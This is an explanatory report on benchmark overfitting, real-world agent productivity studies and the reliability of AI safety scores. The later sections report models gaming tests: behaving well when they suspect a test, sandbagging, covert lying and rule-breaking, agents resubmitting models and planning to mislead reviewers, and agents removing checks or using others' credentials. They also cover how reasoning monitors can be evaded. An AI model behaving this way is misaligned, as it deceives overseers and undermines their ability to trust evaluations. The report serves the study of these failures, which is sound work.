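If benchmark gains mostly didn't carry over to real work, agents should have made little progress on work that people pay for. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale AI, tests this with 240 projects from Upwork freelancers, including architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

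In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether it meets the client's brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement, but evaluators will agree most of the time if nearly all the work is obviously bad. The main leaderboard uses projects that Scale Labs keeps private, so developers cannot simply train on them.

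When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. If these are shares of all 240 projects, the best result rose from 6 projects to 38. IT Brew, citing the index, later reported that the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeed "around a fifth of the time", but did not give exact scores.

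This rise is not due to the models alone. At the launch, agents worked in simpler harnesses with a budget of $30 per project. Newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. No published comparison separates the effects of these changes from those of the models. Still, it matters little to a client paying for a finished animation whether the model or the harness improved.

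This is the best evidence in the section that agents' real ability rose, because people judged complete pieces of work by a demanding standard. The index does not cover all remote work, since it leaves out projects that involve talking with a client. Even on the most favourable figure, agents fail about four projects in five.

The same project found a widening gap between automated and human grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until the overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tried the judge on newer models.

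| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The adjustment produced the close match for the earlier models, so that match is not evidence of accuracy. The gap for the newer models is more than ten points. The Center for AI Safety says this is because checking a 3D model requires skilled use of 3D software, and current models are poor at this. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude. A judge that looks only at the picture will overrate such work. As agents produce better-looking work, a judge with this weakness will make more mistakes, even if no developer has optimised an agent against it.

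The new harness may also have helped widen the gap. If the critic misses the same faults as the judge, revising work until it passes the critic favours work that the judge will overrate. That would be a mild form of fitting to the grader within a single run. The published results can't separate this effect from the judge's own limitations, so they don't show why the gap widened.

### What developers produce with AI

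Field studies look at output in real workplaces rather than on benchmarks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's head of technology had set a goal for each engineer to use AI tools to complete twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) within a year.

The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, though He and colleagues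 argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

He and colleagues found little sign that people were inflating the number of pull requests, for example by splitting one change into several, although a public target gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the additional pull requests were mostly new features and bug fixes, not routine maintenance. The researchers had no measure of how much the added code was worth.

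The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure and would miss the kind of untidy code that METR's maintainers rejected.

The gain also varied with the age of the code. Developers produced 44% more pull requests in projects begun since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This is the reverse of what one might expect from SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs come from long-established projects. However, the newer projects also used different programming languages and tools, and the company's old code was private.

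Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) compared successive kinds of coding tool among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised coding activity, measured by saved code changes, by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%. But the cumulative increase was only 50% in the number of projects and 30% in releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

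Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as deciding what to build and checking the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A simple formula illustrates the effect. Let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of other human work, both starting at 1. If they have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of

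Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of coding rises by 180% and the other work stays the same, total output rises by only about 24%. Even unlimited coding could not raise it by more than 26%.

A small increase in releases is therefore weak evidence for or against overfitting, because a coding agent whose benchmark gains were entirely real would run into the same bottlenecks. Developers might also produce more with an agent even if half of its benchmark gain came from fitting to the test, because the other half would still help them.

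Neither study compared developers who used a heavily optimised model with developers who used a less optimised one. He et al. tried to estimate the effect of each new model generation. They found apparent jumps at the dates of real releases, but also an equally large one in August 2025, a month they had chosen because no relevant model came out. Output was rising throughout the company as people used AI more, so any date would have appeared to mark an improvement. Demirer et al. compared generations of tools, which differ in their models, harnesses and the way people use them, so their results can't isolate the effect of benchmark optimisation either.

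### How a study could separate the two explanations

To distinguish overfitting from narrow measurement, researchers would need to run successive models on the same tasks and have every result graded by both tests and people. METR's study comes close, but its sample was small and its newest model dates from 2025. Held-out benchmark tasks are not enough because they use the same kind of test, which misses the same faults.

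The explanations predict different patterns in the share of passing repairs that maintainers accept.

| Explanation | What should happen to the share accepted as scores rise |
|---|---|
| The agents improved, and the test is narrow | It stays about the same |
| The agents fitted the tests | It falls, even on tasks that old and new agents both pass |
| The new passes come from harder tasks | It falls overall, but not on tasks that both pass |
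| The maintainers became stricter | It also falls for the old agents' repairs when maintainers review them again |

For these comparisons to work, maintainers would have to review repairs by old and new agents together, without knowing which was which, along with some human repairs as a baseline. All the models would need the same harness and budget. Otherwise, a critic added halfway through could change the results, as it may have done in the Remote Labor Index. Agents should also be able to respond to the maintainers' comments, since a fault that an agent fixes after one comment is much less trouble for users than one that remains.

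The tasks would have to be newer than every model in the study. Otherwise, a model might reproduce an official fix it had memorized, which would probably satisfy both the tests and a maintainer, so the gap between the two grades would be uninformative.

Even a fall on tasks that both agents pass would not prove that training towards the benchmark caused it. The automated judge of freelance work became less accurate without any evidence of such training. A more direct test would compare one model before and after training aimed at the benchmark, with nothing else changed.

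Such a study would also have to be much larger than METR's, which had between 30 and 63 passing repairs from each model. If maintainers accepted 40% of an old model's passing repairs and 30% of a new model's, researchers would need about 350 from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

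## Safety scores as targets

Developers also optimise for safety scores, which measure how often a model does something harmful, such as deceiving its user or breaking a rule. A rising safety score is harder to trust than a rising score on bug fixes. Serious failures are rare, so developers have to provoke them with artificial tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

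### Measuring failures that rarely happen

Suppose the theatre's agent deletes a customer's records without permission in one run out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary runs will include no such deletions about 90% of the time. The developers could conclude only that the true rate is probably below 0.3%, because the 95% upper confidence limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. If an edit halved the rate, they would need about 470,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

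Developers build tests around situations where failures are likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, describes a set of difficult conversations based on cases that the company's existing models handled badly. Such a set is useful for comparing models, but OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

Test designers also have to think of a failure before they can test for it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Few people would have written a test for that in advance. OpenAI also turns failures from real use into tests, and reports that improving on them made a model safer in deployment. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and it rebuilt its monitoring in the same period,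 which may also explain the improvement.

Another approach replays real work. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue them. If the model calls a tool, a second model simulates the tool's reply, using a snapshot of the project and the recorded tool calls. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests in a replay are realistic, but an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can still reveal that the situation is artificial.

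### A gain that exists only in tests

Let w be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, a its failure rate in those runs and u its failure rate in the others. The measured failure rate is

M = wa + (1 − w)u.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If a change to its training raises the share of tests it suspects from 20% to 80% and does nothing else, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8.2% to 2.8%. The model still misbehaves just as often when it doesn't suspect a test, which is most of the time in real use. Developers who look only at the score will keep the change. Held-out tests won't expose the problem if the model recognises those too. This is still overfitting, because the gain disappears in real use, which is the kind of task the model is intended for.

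*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, examined a way to reduce "covert actions", which include lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules that forbid such actions. They used 26 test setups with more than 180 environments, well beyond the situations used in training, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

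This gain is large and lasting by the usual standard of held-out tasks. But the models often speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the training made this speculation more explicit. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they added some. At least part of the improvement may therefore be confined to tests. The edits can't show how large that part is, because they affect only the suspicions that a model writes down.

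Recognition can also increase without training against covert actions. In a separate run that trained a model for capabilities, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

The study also found that covert actions increased again when the researchers trained a model further for performance alone. Developers who improve a safety score and then return to optimizing for other benchmarks need to repeat the safety tests.

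### How recognition affects newer models

Anthropic tried to measure how much Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depended on recognizing tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how the company's researchers found internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content and suppressed them as the model ran. The model then mentioned tests much less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognizing tests explained only part of its improvement.

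The internal signals matter because models don't always put their suspicions into words, as Anthropic acknowledges for Claude Mythos 5. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state to examine transcripts of automated safety audits. A judge then scored how far recognition of the test had shaped a concrete choice. Recognition had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show the size or direction of the effect. In the formula, they help to estimate w but not the difference between a and u. Anthropic had earlier described the behavioural effects in Claude Sonnet 5 as modest.

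*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the effect of adding one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment, but it suggests that developers can't assume a small effect in one version will stay small in the next. On *CheatBench*, by contrast, agents that voiced a suspicion that they were being tested cheated more often than the others. That comparison used other models and didn't vary the prompt in a controlled way, so the tasks that aroused suspicion may also have been the most tempting ones.

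Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with how the models behaved in similar situations in real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote about being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

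The models' beliefs about the test's purpose may explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it tested respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it tested resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction would have reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the test cases to real ones.

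Developers therefore can't correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. They may still be able to compare models, since those that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. But this pattern comes from only six models, so it is weak evidence for choosing between two similar versions.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a related problem, because a low score on them is reassuring. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned a model could recognise such a test and deliberately underperform, for example to improve its chances of release.

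### Automated hill-climbing on ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes the most detailed case for optimising safety scores. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would make small open-weight models safer. The ten target failures were sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

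Five agents worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again. The agents shared their results. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test examples. A monitor read their code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or took answers from a stronger model.

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure together. If b is the untrained model's score on a benchmark, s the trained model's score and 1 a perfect score, the share of the possible improvement achieved is

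c = (s − b) / (1 − b).

The agents' target was the geometric mean of c over the benchmarks. A method that achieves 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third has an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so a trick that works on only some benchmarks scores 0. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the gain didn't carry over to other tests.

| Check on the final methods | Result |
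|---|---|
| A benchmark for each failure that the agents never saw | The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour over one to five turns | Safer on almost every failure and length of conversation |
| The same training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gain on the unseen benchmark remained |

For the last two checks, Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods. The Petri audit is the cleanest test because they didn't use its results to choose anything.

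They tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following to look for side effects. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the one for the original model. This rule tolerates moderate losses: if each interval extended three points either way, a method that lowered the score by five points would pass. The tests also would not reveal damage to untested abilities such as programming, and the models fine-tuned for SWE-bench show that training on one kind of task can harm performance on a closely related one.

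Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated during the search in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard by luck, but none of the cheating attempts became a final method.

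In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to fix all ten failures at once. The researchers rejected any data that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model recognize tests more often, or made it refuse more harmless requests. After more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the Petri audit, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The researchers used Petri to guide this search, so the 65% may be slightly too high. The check for test recognition is still an important safeguard, because it blocks the false gain in the formula to the extent that the researchers can detect recognition.

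Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests only approximate behaviour in deployment, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap because safety gains were lost in the OpenAI and Apollo study. The method also requires a failure that someone can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on research tasks that are hard to check, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave developers confident in an unsafe model.

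### Safety or general ability

A safety score may also rise because models are becoming generally more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by comparing 26 chat models' scores on ability and safety benchmarks. They put twelve ability benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation and served as a capability score. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

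Ren and colleagues treated correlations with the capability score below 40% as low. Ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common tests of alignment with human preferences, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with the capability score. A company could therefore raise its scores on these tests just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

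A high correlation doesn't prove that the safety gain is false, because a more capable model may cause fewer accidents. The 26 models also ranged from very weak to strong, and the correlation might be lower among models of similar ability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mostly measure whether people like an answer, so their results provide little evidence about tests of deception or covert actions.

Later evidence shows that safety scores can change independently of capability. Chen and colleagues raised safety scores while largely preserving capability, so capability can't explain those gains. In the other direction, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. Ren and colleagues' recommendation to publish every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability still makes sense,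 particularly since more capable models are better at spotting artificial tests, which is another way capability can raise a safety score.

### Harm in the trajectory and outside it

An agent's trajectory can reveal harmful actions even when the result is correct. OpenAI uses auditor agents that repeatedly change tasks and environments to find ways a model might misbehave. These agents found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, or invented replacement records without telling the user. A grader that checks only the finished work could pass all of these runs.

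A reader also has to compare what the agent claims with what it did. When peralice's grader flagged runs of Fable 5.2 for cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. Closer inspection showed that the numbers the model used to describe its solution differed from those in its code.

A plan is harder to detect when the agent doesn't write it down. Chen and colleagues' monitor could read the agents' reasoning, in which one called resubmission "just a lottery" and another planned how to defend a forbidden method to the reviewer. Resubmitting an unchanged model leaves evidence in the agent's actions, but without the reasoning, an attempt to mislead a reviewer might look like an honest mistake. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could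 underperform on tests without being detected. This result shows what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than Sol. Still, Transformer quotes OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak as saying that monitoring a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now".

Even a complete record of a test can't contain behaviour that appears only outside tests, so developers also have to monitor real use. Rare failures are hard to detect there too. If the theatre's agent handles 500 requests a day, it will delete a customer's records about once every 20 days. Developers who watch every run for a week after an update will see no deletion about 70% of the time if the update changed nothing, and about 84% if it halved the rate, so a week without deletions is only weak evidence that the update helped.
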